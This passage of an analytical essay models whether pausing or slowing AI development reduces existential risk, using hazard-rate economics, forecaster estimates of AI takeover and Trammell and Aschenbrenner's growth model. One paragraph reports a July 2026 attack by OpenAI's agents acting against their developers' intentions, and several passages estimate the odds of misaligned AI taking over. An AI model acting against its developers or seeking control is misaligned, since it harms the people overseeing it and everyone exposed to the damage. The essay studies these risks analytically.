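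All these figures exclude AI, but b also includes the state hazard of the models that stay in use during a pause. Gan's model includes a figure for this hazard, which he gets by spreading the hazard implied by the AI Futures Project's 75 percent over rising levels of capability. At the first level, where AI can fully automate software engineering, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month. Without further safety research, that is 2.8 percent a year, about 30 times Ord's figure for all other threats combined. In Gan's scenario, continued research lowers the total for a twelve-month pause to 1.8 percent.

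This hazard is calculated from the 75 percent and Gan's assumption that half of the danger is state hazard, not observed. The figure would double if all the danger were state hazard, and would be zero if all of it came from taking new steps. It is also proportional to the cumulative hazard of AI development, H. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent instead of 75, the same model gives a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year at the start, which is still more than twice Ord's total for everything except AI.

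The figure also depends on when the pause begins. A pause before AI can automate software engineering would have a lower hazard. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the state hazard 13 months later is about 0.025 a month, roughly ten times as high, and a pause begun then would start at that level.

The hazard of existing AI could also grow during a pause. Companies may publish their models or have them stolen, other developers may learn to train equally capable ones more cheaply, and users may find ways to make existing models more capable. Safety methods developed at a leading company won't protect anyone from a stolen model whose new owner ignores them. If the state hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles annually as capabilities spread, five years of waiting add about 3.1 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.5 if the hazard stays constant.

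The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence that this hazard isn't zero, because it shows that existing systems can act against their developers' intentions in the real world. But one incident isn't enough to estimate the annual probability of existential catastrophe. That would require knowing what share of such attacks would lead to an irreversible loss of control, and there are no past cases to count.

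Safety evaluations have a similar limitation. Testers measure how often a model does something dangerous when they give it the opportunity. To estimate b from that rate, one would also need to know how often such opportunities arise in real use, how often people would fail to stop the model, and how often the damage would be permanent. A high rate of dangerous behaviour in a test is a good reason to expect some hazard, but it isn't enough to determine whether the annual hazard is 1 percent or one in a million.

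### How dangerous AI development might be

Estimates of the danger from AI itself vary even more than those of b. The highest in the table below is the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. It applies to the 18 months the project expects full-speed development to take to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

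AI researchers give lower numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

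| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | H | Average annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of human control | 18 months at full speed | 75% | 1.39 | 92% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | To 2100 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.37% |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, medians | Extinction or similar loss of power | Mostly unspecified; a century for this conversion | 5–10% | 0.05–0.11 | 0.05–0.11% |
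| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | 10% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, specialists | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.004 | 0.005% |

The annual rates for AI are useful only for comparison, because the break-even rule uses the total, H. They also make the gap between the estimates look larger than it is. The 92 percent rate is an average over a year and a half of extremely rapid change, while Samotsvety's estimate covers 78 years, many of which may pass without any dangerous AI. A hazard rate of 92 percent a year means about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

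The AI Futures Project's figure assumes full-speed development, while the estimates that run to 2100 include the chance that dangerous AI arrives later or never. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then at 70 percent. The chance of catastrophe if it arrives is then 36 percent, and H is 0.44 rather than 0.29. H in the rule should be the hazard of going ahead, so an estimate with a fixed end date is usually too low.

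A fixed end date also makes delay look better than it is. Postponing a dangerous system from 2090 to 2110 would cut its risk "by 2100" to zero without making the system any safer. Measuring how quickly safety research reduces the danger requires comparing the same system at different launch dates, and none of these surveys included that comparison.

### What the numbers are based on

Almost all of these figures are personal judgements. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told an interviewer in 2019 that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and added that "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird warns that people who made such estimates had often seen each other's figures and talked at length. Several similar numbers may therefore contain little more information than one.

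The estimates in the researchers' survey depended heavily on the wording of the question, which varied between randomly chosen groups. The median was 5 percent for catastrophe from AI advances in general but 10 percent for catastrophe caused only by losing control of AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. If a change in wording doubles H, it halves the rate of safety progress that the break-even rule requires.

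People who study the same danger can also disagree by several orders of magnitude. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the coming century at 0.0002 percent. That is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure, although Ord's also includes other permanent catastrophes. Fodor cautioned against taking his own numbers very seriously and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed. Ord meant his estimates to indicate the right order of magnitude and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. That range seems too narrow, at least for pandemics and AI, given how much informed people disagree.

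A group's estimate also depends on whether its answers are summarized by the median or the mean. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the median forecast that nobody would be alive in 2100 was 1 percent and the mean was 8 percent. Over the 80 years that Aird uses, these convert to annual hazards of about 0.013 and 0.10 percent. The median ignores how high the highest answers are. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the added risk from waiting another year is the average of their hazards. But a few careless or extreme answers can distort the mean more easily, and nobody can reward forecasters for being right about extinction.

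### The estimates in the break-even rule

A year of waiting breaks even when it removes a fraction b/H of the later AI hazard. The table takes b and H from the same people where possible, because people who are pessimistic about one danger are often pessimistic about others. The superforecasters provide a low pair, Ord a middle pair and Gan's scenario a high pair. In the high pair, b is the 2.8 percent state hazard of existing AI plus Ord's 0.09 percent for other threats. The other two pairs exclude existing AI from b.

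| Source of the pair | b per year | Chance of AI catastrophe | Fall in H needed in one year | Chance of AI catastrophe after that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 2022 superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.38% | 2.1% | 0.372% |
| 2022 specialists | 0.04% | 3% | 1.3% | 2.96% |
| Middle: Ord | 0.09% | 10% | 0.9% | 9.92% |
| 2008 conference survey | 0.17% | 5% | 3.4% | 4.84% |
| High: Gan's scenario | 2.9% | 75% | 2.1% | 74.3% |

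The values of b and H each vary by a factor of more than 300, but the required fall varies only by a factor of four. The superforecasters' estimates and Gan's scenario give very different values of b and H, yet both imply a required fall of 2.1 percent a year. Safety research would have to progress fast enough to halve the AI hazard in about 20 years on the 2008 figures, 33 years on the superforecasters' or Gan's, or 80 years on Ord's.

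Existing AI makes the requirement stricter. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard from existing AI starts at about 2 percent of H a year. This hazard is proportional to H, so the percentage is the same at any overall level of AI risk. If it also applied to the other four pairs, the required fall in the AI hazard would rise to between 2.9 and 5.4 percent a year. Research would then have to be on course to halve the AI hazard within about 13 to 24 years.

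Combining estimates from people with very different views can produce a very wide range of answers. With the superforecasters' b and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for AI, a year of waiting is justified if it removes as little as 0.006 percent of the AI hazard. With the b from the 2008 survey and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI, it would have to remove about 45 percent.

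## If the level of technology sets the hazard, delay prolongs the danger

A year of delay reduces total risk only if it lowers the later hazard by more than the year itself adds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, waiting alone never lowers the later hazard, because the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology humanity has reached, A. They define technology broadly, so A includes both the skill to engineer a deadly virus and the vaccines that would stop it. If progress halts for ten years, A stays where it is, and the dangers at higher levels are just as great when progress resumes. The halt adds ten years of hazard without reducing the hazard that comes later, so safety productivity in the break-even rule is zero.

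### Adding up hazard by technology level

Cumulative hazard is normally a sum over years. But if the hazard rate depends only on A, and A passes each level once on its way up, one can add up the hazard level by level instead. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there. With δ(A) for the hazard rate at level A, and dA/dt for the speed of progress,

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

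The term 1/(dA/dt) is the time humanity takes to gain one unit of technology. Slower progress lengthens this time without changing δ(A), so it can only increase H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has to pass through three levels before it is safe.

| Technology level | Hazard rate per year | Years at normal speed | Hazard added at normal speed | Hazard added at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
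| Early | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Late | 0.2% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 40 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The chance of getting through is 79 percent at normal speed and 63 percent at half speed. At double speed it is 89 percent.

Doubling the speed of progress raises the hazard over the first ten years. At normal speed, humanity spends that decade at the early level and faces a cumulative hazard of 0.01. At double speed, it reaches the middle level after five years, and the decade's hazard is 0.055. Looking only at this decade creates what Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as an illusion of risky growth, because a larger reduction in hazard comes later. They accept that people who care mostly about the near future have a reason to slow down.

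Speeding up helps only if humanity stays ahead of the original schedule. Suppose it rushes through the early level in five years but then slows down and reaches the late level on the original date. It spends five fewer years at 0.1 percent and five more at 1 percent. In this model, that raises H from 0.23 to 0.275, so rushing to a dangerous level and pausing there is worse than not rushing at all.

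### Two possible futures

If the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep the total hazard finite, faster progress raises the chance of survival. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, and speeding up for a while doesn't lower humanity's long-run chance of survival, which is already zero. In this model, anyone who hopes for a long future should therefore want to get through the time of perils quickly.

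A permanent change in the speed of growth can even determine whether humanity has any chance of surviving forever. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year now and is inversely proportional to A. If A grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard rate falls by about 2 percent a year and adds up to 0.05 over all future years, which gives humanity a 95 percent chance of surviving forever. If A instead grows each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2 percent of today's level, the hazard rate falls too slowly and its total grows without limit. Humanity then has no chance of surviving forever, but it still has a 61 percent chance of lasting a million years. A future with no chance of lasting forever can therefore be very long, and people who care about its expected length shouldn't treat all such futures as equally bad.

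### Permanent stagnation

Permanent stagnation at any positive hazard rate rules out long-run survival, because H then grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of repeating past development with a hypothetical shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

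How soon a catastrophe would happen depends on the hazard rate that remains when progress stops. Aschenbrenner presented the first draft of the argument in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, and a reader writing as riceissa questioned this part of it. Riceissa thought that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard would first drop sharply because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Starting from Ord's estimates, riceissa removed AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, and arrived at a risk of 0.3 to 4 percent a century.

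A defender of the model replied that Ord's figures mostly describe dangers that will arrive later this century. If the current hazard is 1 percent a century, most of it probably comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, and a halt might reduce it only to 0.8 percent. Catastrophe eventually occurs under all these estimates, but the expected wait is about 2,500 years at 4 percent a century, 12,000 years at 0.8 percent and 33,000 years at 0.3 percent.

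The same discussion also raised the more serious difficulty that a halt to new products and weapons need not halt safety work. If people kept developing clean energy, vaccines and better relations between countries while everything else stood still, the hazard rate could continue to fall, perhaps to zero. Stagnation is fatal in the model because A includes safety technology, which stops advancing too.

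The result also applies only to a halt that never ends. A ten-year pause adds only ten years of hazard. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's essay on the paper, nevertheless treats the certainty of catastrophe under frozen progress as an objection to pausing technology in general.

### Why a richer society might buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simple model does not explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. They admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous until now, then under this model we can only blindly hope that the trend will reverse. They therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process.

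Technology now determines how much society could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that it does consume. Actual consumption is C = Ax. The hazard function is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Because α is above zero, better technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. Because β is greater than α, society can lower the hazard by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. The last condition, that β is above 1, gives safety spending diminishing returns. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard halves too.

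How much the planner spends depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At consumption level C, one more unit is worth C^(−γ), so a given percentage increase is worth an amount proportional to C^(1−γ). If γ is 1, a 1 percent increase is worth the same to rich and poor. If γ is 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much values that increase about 29 percent less.

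Raising x by 1 percent raises the hazard by about β percent. The harm is that increase multiplied by v, the value the planner places on humanity's future. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, the gain from a little more consumption must equal the harm:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

A poor society has not reached this point. Consumption is worth a lot and the future comparatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the left side falls (if γ is above 1) while δ and v rise. Once the two sides are equal, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise reducing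 it.

The condition also shows why γ has to exceed 1. Rearranging it gives δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv), so the hazard falls only if the value of a percentage gain in consumption shrinks relative to the value of the future.

- If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so v levels off. C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as consumption grows, and the hazard falls exponentially. Total hazard is finite and humanity can survive.
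- If γ is exactly 1, v keeps growing, but only in a straight line. The hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.
- If γ is below 1, v eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

When γ is below 1, growth can shorten humanity's expected future. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, for an expected future of about 200 years. A society that stopped growing when its hazard was 0.1 percent a year could expect 1,000 years. So the case against stagnation depends on γ as well as on the time spent at each level of technology.

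Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics. The choice is reasonable, but the evidence for such estimates comes from people at present levels of wealth, and the model applies the figure to societies many times richer.

The result holds even if the planner doesn't care about the distant future. With γ above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially at any positive discount rate, although impatience delays the fall and raises the peak. A proportional increase in technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate. Economic growth can therefore partly achieve what philosophers have sought by persuading people to value future generations.

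Policy strengthens the case for speed in two ways. Faster growth makes society rich enough to pay for safety sooner. A planner who expects faster growth also places more value on the future, which can justify stricter safety measures even before society gets richer.

Growth that slows too much has nearly the same effect as stagnation. Suppose technology stops growing exponentially and instead grows as a power of time. With the simulation's values, that power has to be greater than 5 for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. With a power of 4, for example, the hazard would fall too slowly.

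### The simulation and a ten-year standstill

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the remaining values so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, matching Stern's figure, and begins to fall around year 100. On this path, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival from today. That figure is illustrative, since they chose both the present hazard and the approximate date of its peak.

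The hazard peaks at just under 0.2 percent a year and then falls slowly. The rate of decline eventually settles at 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard takes well over a century to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. Safety also becomes so expensive that, three centuries after the peak, people consume less than 3 percent of what they could, although that is still more than ten times what they consume today.

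Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years, making it 22 percent more advanced. The hazard immediately rises from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year. But humanity skips ten years of hazard that would have added up to 0.011, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the reverse case, technology stays at today's level for ten years, then growth resumes as before. This adds ten years of hazard at 0.1 percent a year, or 0.01 in total, which multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−0.01) and lowers it from 65 to about 64.4 percent. The loss is slightly smaller than the gain from the leap, because the leap skips years when the hazard would have been rising. A century-long standstill would reduce the chance of survival to 59 percent. A ten-year standstill at peak hazard would reduce it by a little over one percentage point.

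These losses are modest, and a small amount of safety progress would cancel them. A survival chance of 65 percent corresponds to an H of 0.43. A year of waiting at 0.1 percent breaks even if it lowers H by about 0.23 percent, a much weaker requirement than that implied by any of the published pairs of estimates. Delay always does harm in this model, but so little that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing while waiting.

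The planner's behaviour is also too simple. In the simulation, society spends nothing on safety until the peak, then quickly starts making large sacrifices, whereas real societies have already started making some. Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because it includes the consumption people give up when regulators block dangerous products. They note that changing the hazard function slightly would let safety spending start earlier without altering its long-run behaviour.

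### How the paper changed

The paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner began as a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019. In that draft, the hazard depends on total consumption and total safety spending. The parameter ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. What happens as the economy grows depends on ε − β. If it is negative, the hazard falls to zero even if society never increases the share it spends on safety. If it is moderately positive, the hazard rises and then falls. If it is very large and research quickly gets harder, nothing can prevent a catastrophe.

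The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published a version in 2020 and replaced it in 2024 with the joint paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The early versions claimed that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

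Thorstad doubts that there is a time of perils, but he considered this the best argument for one. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the early model ties the danger to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. A society that consumes less still knows how to make a virus. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it survives his criticism. It answers only part of the objection, because in the model a society that gives up half its consumption still cuts every risk by the same proportion, including the risk from engineered viruses, however easily someone could make one in secret.

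Trammell and Aschenbrenner also narrowed their claim about speed. In a 2024 abstract, they conclude that faster technological development typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In a later abstract, they limit this conclusion to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up every kind of technology equally.

In a version published in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask instead how fast technology should grow if the only aim is to minimise existential risk. They conclude that the best rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it society has to choose between wealth and safety.

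A passage that 2PM quotes from this version explains why the safest speed of growth can be finite. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the number of risky experiments run at once, faster growth makes the steps to new technology more dangerous. The safest speed balances this step hazard against the state hazard of staying at the current level of technology, and it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

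2PM concludes that risk has to be "outrun", which goes further than the passage it quotes. If there is a safest speed, technology can grow too fast as well as too slowly, and slowing down to that speed would reduce the risk. Someone who, like Amodei, wants AI to slow down but not stop could accept the 2025 result and argue that AI is now advancing faster than the safest speed.

### Balanced progress and good policy

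Trammell and Aschenbrenner attach two main conditions to their argument for speed. The first is that all technologies advance together. Advancing vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down both. The second is that safety improves with technology. In an example they give where safety improves with the passage of time instead, faster technology makes catastrophe certain.

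This condition matters a lot for frontier AI, because most proposals would delay AI and leave other research alone. After a ten-year delay of this kind, humanity would reach each level of AI with ten more years of progress in computer security and medicine, but also in engineering viruses. We can't tell from the sum over levels of A whether that is safer, because the delay changes which technologies humanity has at each stage as well as how fast it moves through the stages. The argument applies directly only to a slowdown that affects all technologies equally.

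The Faster, please! newsletter article *AI acceleration*, which draws on the 2024 version of the paper, overlooks this. In its example, safe AI takes ten steps, and taking them in five years means less exposure than taking them in twenty. That is correct for state hazard, but going faster doesn't lower step hazard, and people may take the steps more carefully over twenty years. The article concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but the paper's argument is about technology in general and doesn't establish that.

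The second condition is good policy. The planner in the model has no rivals and always balances consumption against safety correctly, given how much it discounts the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think real policy falls far short of this, even for a society that discounts the future. If policy is bad enough for long enough, faster progress can raise the total risk.

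The discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* reproduces a related criticism that Shulman made of the first draft. Countries may build dangerous technology because they fear losing a war, and that fear doesn't disappear as they get richer. If he is right, wealth alone won't reduce the hazard, and the falling half of the Kuznets curve depends on whether countries can cooperate.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads society to severely restrict dangerous technology sooner. They note that their paper does not argue against regulating AI, and they distinguish their position from that of the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto they read as possibly opposing any such restriction.

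### A peak as high as AI's

The argument may also fail if the danger ahead is much greater than the danger now. In an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant who had artificial general intelligence in mind suggested that the argument probably fails if the peak risk is high enough. If risk is still low but would become very high before it fell, stopping might be better than continuing.

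Whether this is right depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose passing through the peak carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project's figure, with no hazard afterward, while a permanent halt leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. For almost 1,400 years, humanity is more likely to be alive under the halt. After that, passing through the peak gives the better chance of survival, because that chance stays at 25 percent while the halted society's keeps falling. If the hazard during the halt were 0.01 percent a year, the two chances would be equal only after almost 14,000 years.

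A high peak, however, supports a temporary delay only if waiting lowers the peak. A high peak makes crossing it quickly more valuable, since halving the time spent there would raise the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent. The same participant said that raising the share of resources that goes to safety could flatten the peak without slowing growth.

AI may also arrive before risk starts to fall along the Kuznets curve. Riceissa noted that the graphs in the first draft covered centuries, whereas people worried about AI usually expect the outcome to be settled within 20 to 100 years. Over the first hundred years, faster growth appeared to raise the risk. A defender of the model agreed that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth might never arrive, but said that choosing a higher growth rate would compress the curve into less time.

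The dangerous period that the AI Futures Project describes lasts only 18 months. At 2 percent growth, people would become about 3 percent richer in that time, which would hardly change their willingness to pay for safety. AI might make the economy grow much faster, but that would help only if people became richer and governments responded before the danger passed its peak.

The planner in the model could respond without waiting to get richer, because the balance between consumption and safety also depends on the hazard. With the simulation's values, a planner facing Gan's state hazard of 2.8 percent a year from existing AI would give up roughly half of all consumption to reduce it. No government comes close to this. Either the hazard is far below Gan's figure, or safety spending is far below what even an impatient planner would choose. In the second case, the model's optimistic results about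 policy don't describe the present.

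## Conditions under which slower development lowers total risk

If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, slowing down makes humanity spend longer at each dangerous level. A slowdown can lower total risk if it also affects something else, such as how well protected people are when they reach a level, or whether they reach it at all.

### Safety that improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example in which faster growth is fatal. The hazard rate at time t is

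δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2)

where A is the level of technology. The second term is a safety factor. It stands for policies and tools that improve every year, whatever happens to A. After one year it has cut the hazard at any given level of technology to a quarter, and after nine years to a hundredth.

Suppose technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, so that a larger k means faster growth. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and adding it up over all future time gives

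H = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1

If k is 1 or more, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore changes it from finite to infinite, which reduces humanity's chance of surviving forever to zero.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and follows the same curves. With k at 0.5, humanity has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. With k at 1.5, it has an 83 percent chance of lasting a century, 54 percent of lasting a thousand years and 14 percent of lasting ten thousand. If technology stops growing, the chance of surviving forever is 99 percent. Permanent stagnation is the safest path here because safety keeps improving without new technology, whereas it makes catastrophe certain when only the technology level matters.

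Slower growth always lowers total risk in this example because more technology is always more dangerous, and at every date the slower path has less technology and the same safety factor. The choice is harder if humanity can become safe only by passing through a dangerous level of technology. Suppose that technology passes through the three levels from the previous section, with hazards of 0.1, 1 and 0.2 percent a year, and that safety work lowers the hazard at every level over time.

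| Rate at which safety work lowers the hazard, per year | Chance of getting through at normal speed | Chance at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 63% |
| 2% | 86% | 81% |
| 4% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 96% | 98% |

Developing AI at half speed doubles the time spent exposed to the risks of each capability level, but it also gives safety work longer to make that level less dangerous. The two effects cancel out at about 4 percent a year.

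Some protections take time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, note that governments need time to put legal rules into effect, and that some side effects of a technology may become visible only with time. They also suggest a version of their model in which harms are harder to repair once a technology has spread widely, which would make a year of waiting more useful before the technology spreads than after.

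*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly assumes that safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month as long as safety research keeps the same share of computing power. But safety research may depend on stronger models. Researchers can't study a failure that no model shows yet, and Amodei thinks they get much more done with current models than they could with those available a few years ago. If safety knowledge came only with new models, halving the speed of development would leave humanity no better protected at each capability level and exposed to the risk for twice as long.

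### Hazard that rises with speed

Progress can also be dangerous because it is fast. To study this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, dA/dt. Leaving policy aside, their hazard function is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed raises the hazard rate. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, but it also halves the time humanity takes to gain each unit of technology. The cumulative hazard is therefore

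H = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect on it if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of halving the speed over a stretch of progress that humanity would otherwise have a 67 percent chance of surviving.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at half speed, relative to normal | Cumulative hazard at half speed, relative to normal | Chance of survival at half speed |
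|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 82% |

If each new technology is treated as an experiment, ζ determines whether running two experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other. The economist Charles Jones has compared technological development to Russian roulette. In his model, which corresponds to a ζ of 1, each advance carries a risk that delay doesn't reduce. Gan makes the same assumption for AI, arguing that training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however quickly developers reach that point.

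Slower development leaves more time for testing, which is a good reason to think ζ is above 1 for AI. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and testers find half of the remaining dangerous flaws every three months, so a quarter of the flaws get through. If the developer releases the same models every three months, half get through. Each model is then twice as dangerous and twice as many arrive per year, so the yearly hazard quadruples, which corresponds to a ζ of 2. But if the flaws appear only in real use, extra testing time removes none of them and ζ is 1.

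ζ could also be below 1. People may be able to keep up exceptional precautions for only a year or two, in which case the precautions would cover a larger share of a fast development period than of a slow one. Faster development might also mean fewer, larger jumps between models. Three large jumps are safer than six small ones if a large jump is less than twice as dangerous as a small one. Whether that is true depends on how well safety methods carry over to a much stronger model, and they seem more likely to carry over badly.

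Real technologies also have state hazard, which slower progress increases. Without any gain in safety knowledge, slowing down a little lowers the total only if

ζ > 1/(share of the yearly hazard that comes from steps)

Suppose progress at its present speed would take ten years to reach safety, with a state hazard of 1 percent a year and a step hazard of 4 percent a year. Steps make up four-fifths of the hazard, so slowing down lowers risk only if ζ is above 1.25. If ζ is 2, halving the speed lowers the cumulative hazard from 0.5 to 0.4. Slowing to a quarter of the present speed raises it to 0.5 again, because humanity then spends forty years exposed to the state hazard. There can therefore be a safest speed that is neither zero nor unlimited. In Gan's scenario, half of the hazard comes from steps, so ζ would need to exceed 2. Since Gan sets it to 1, slower development lowers risk in his model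 only by giving safety knowledge time to grow.

A ζ above 1 also makes uneven progress dangerous. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power quadruples in a year and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A lab that pauses for a year and then puts its usual half of its computing power into research would therefore resume at twice its old speed. If ζ is 2, the step hazard of each capability gain is at first twice what it would have been without the pause. The pause could then raise the total risk unless researchers learned enough during it. The lab could avoid this jump in speed by using only an eighth of its computing power for research, which would restore its old pace.

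With good policy, faster development can be safer even when ζ is above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who already gives up some consumption for safety responds to faster progress by giving up more. A brief acceleration then raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly a cut in consumption lowers the hazard and γ is the curvature of utility. With the values from their state-hazard simulation, this threshold is 5. Before the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, as is the case at present in that simulation, the threshold is still 1.

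The threshold rises so far partly because one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. If halving consumption halves the risk, running two experiments at once rather than in sequence requires one period of sacrifice instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this isn't always realistic. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works for any number of biological experiments, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A technique for detecting deception might work on many models, but evaluators still have to test each one.

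### Stopping before the dangerous step

Suppose ten steps remain before humanity is safe, and each has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at any speed. The chance of getting through all ten is 74 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred, so slowing down does not lower the total risk. If humanity stops for good after the fifth step, it has an 86 percent chance of getting through those five.

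A permanent halt can therefore remove step hazard that a slowdown only postpones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if all the danger comes from taking steps, complete stagnation is the safest path at any ζ above zero. In Jones's model, stopping at some level of technology is also best for human welfare if γ is above 1, because each proportional advance carries the same risk while the benefit of extra wealth keeps shrinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this result fragile, because in their more general model a complete stop is best only under very exact assumptions.

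State hazard weakens the case for a halt because it continues after progress stops. In the example, the last five steps would have added a cumulative hazard of 0.15. If the state hazard at the halted level is a constant 0.1 percent a year, it adds the same amount in about 152 years. After that, taking the five steps would have given humanity a better chance of surviving, assuming that they ended all danger. If the steps had left the same 0.1 percent a year in place, halting would always give humanity the better chance.

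Safety work can continue during a halt to AI progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements to restrain AI, state hazard continues during a pause but falls as safety knowledge grows. If the annual hazard of 0.1 percent in the example falls at a rate of 1 percent a year, it adds up to 0.1 over all future time. This is less than the 0.15 from the five steps, so the halt is safer even in the long run. The case for a permanent halt therefore depends on people continuing to make existing technology safer for a very long time after they stop building anything stronger.

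A slowdown can still reduce step hazard if it leads to a halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that holding a technology back now preserves the option to stop later if people learn that going further is too dangerous.

### Policy that stays bad

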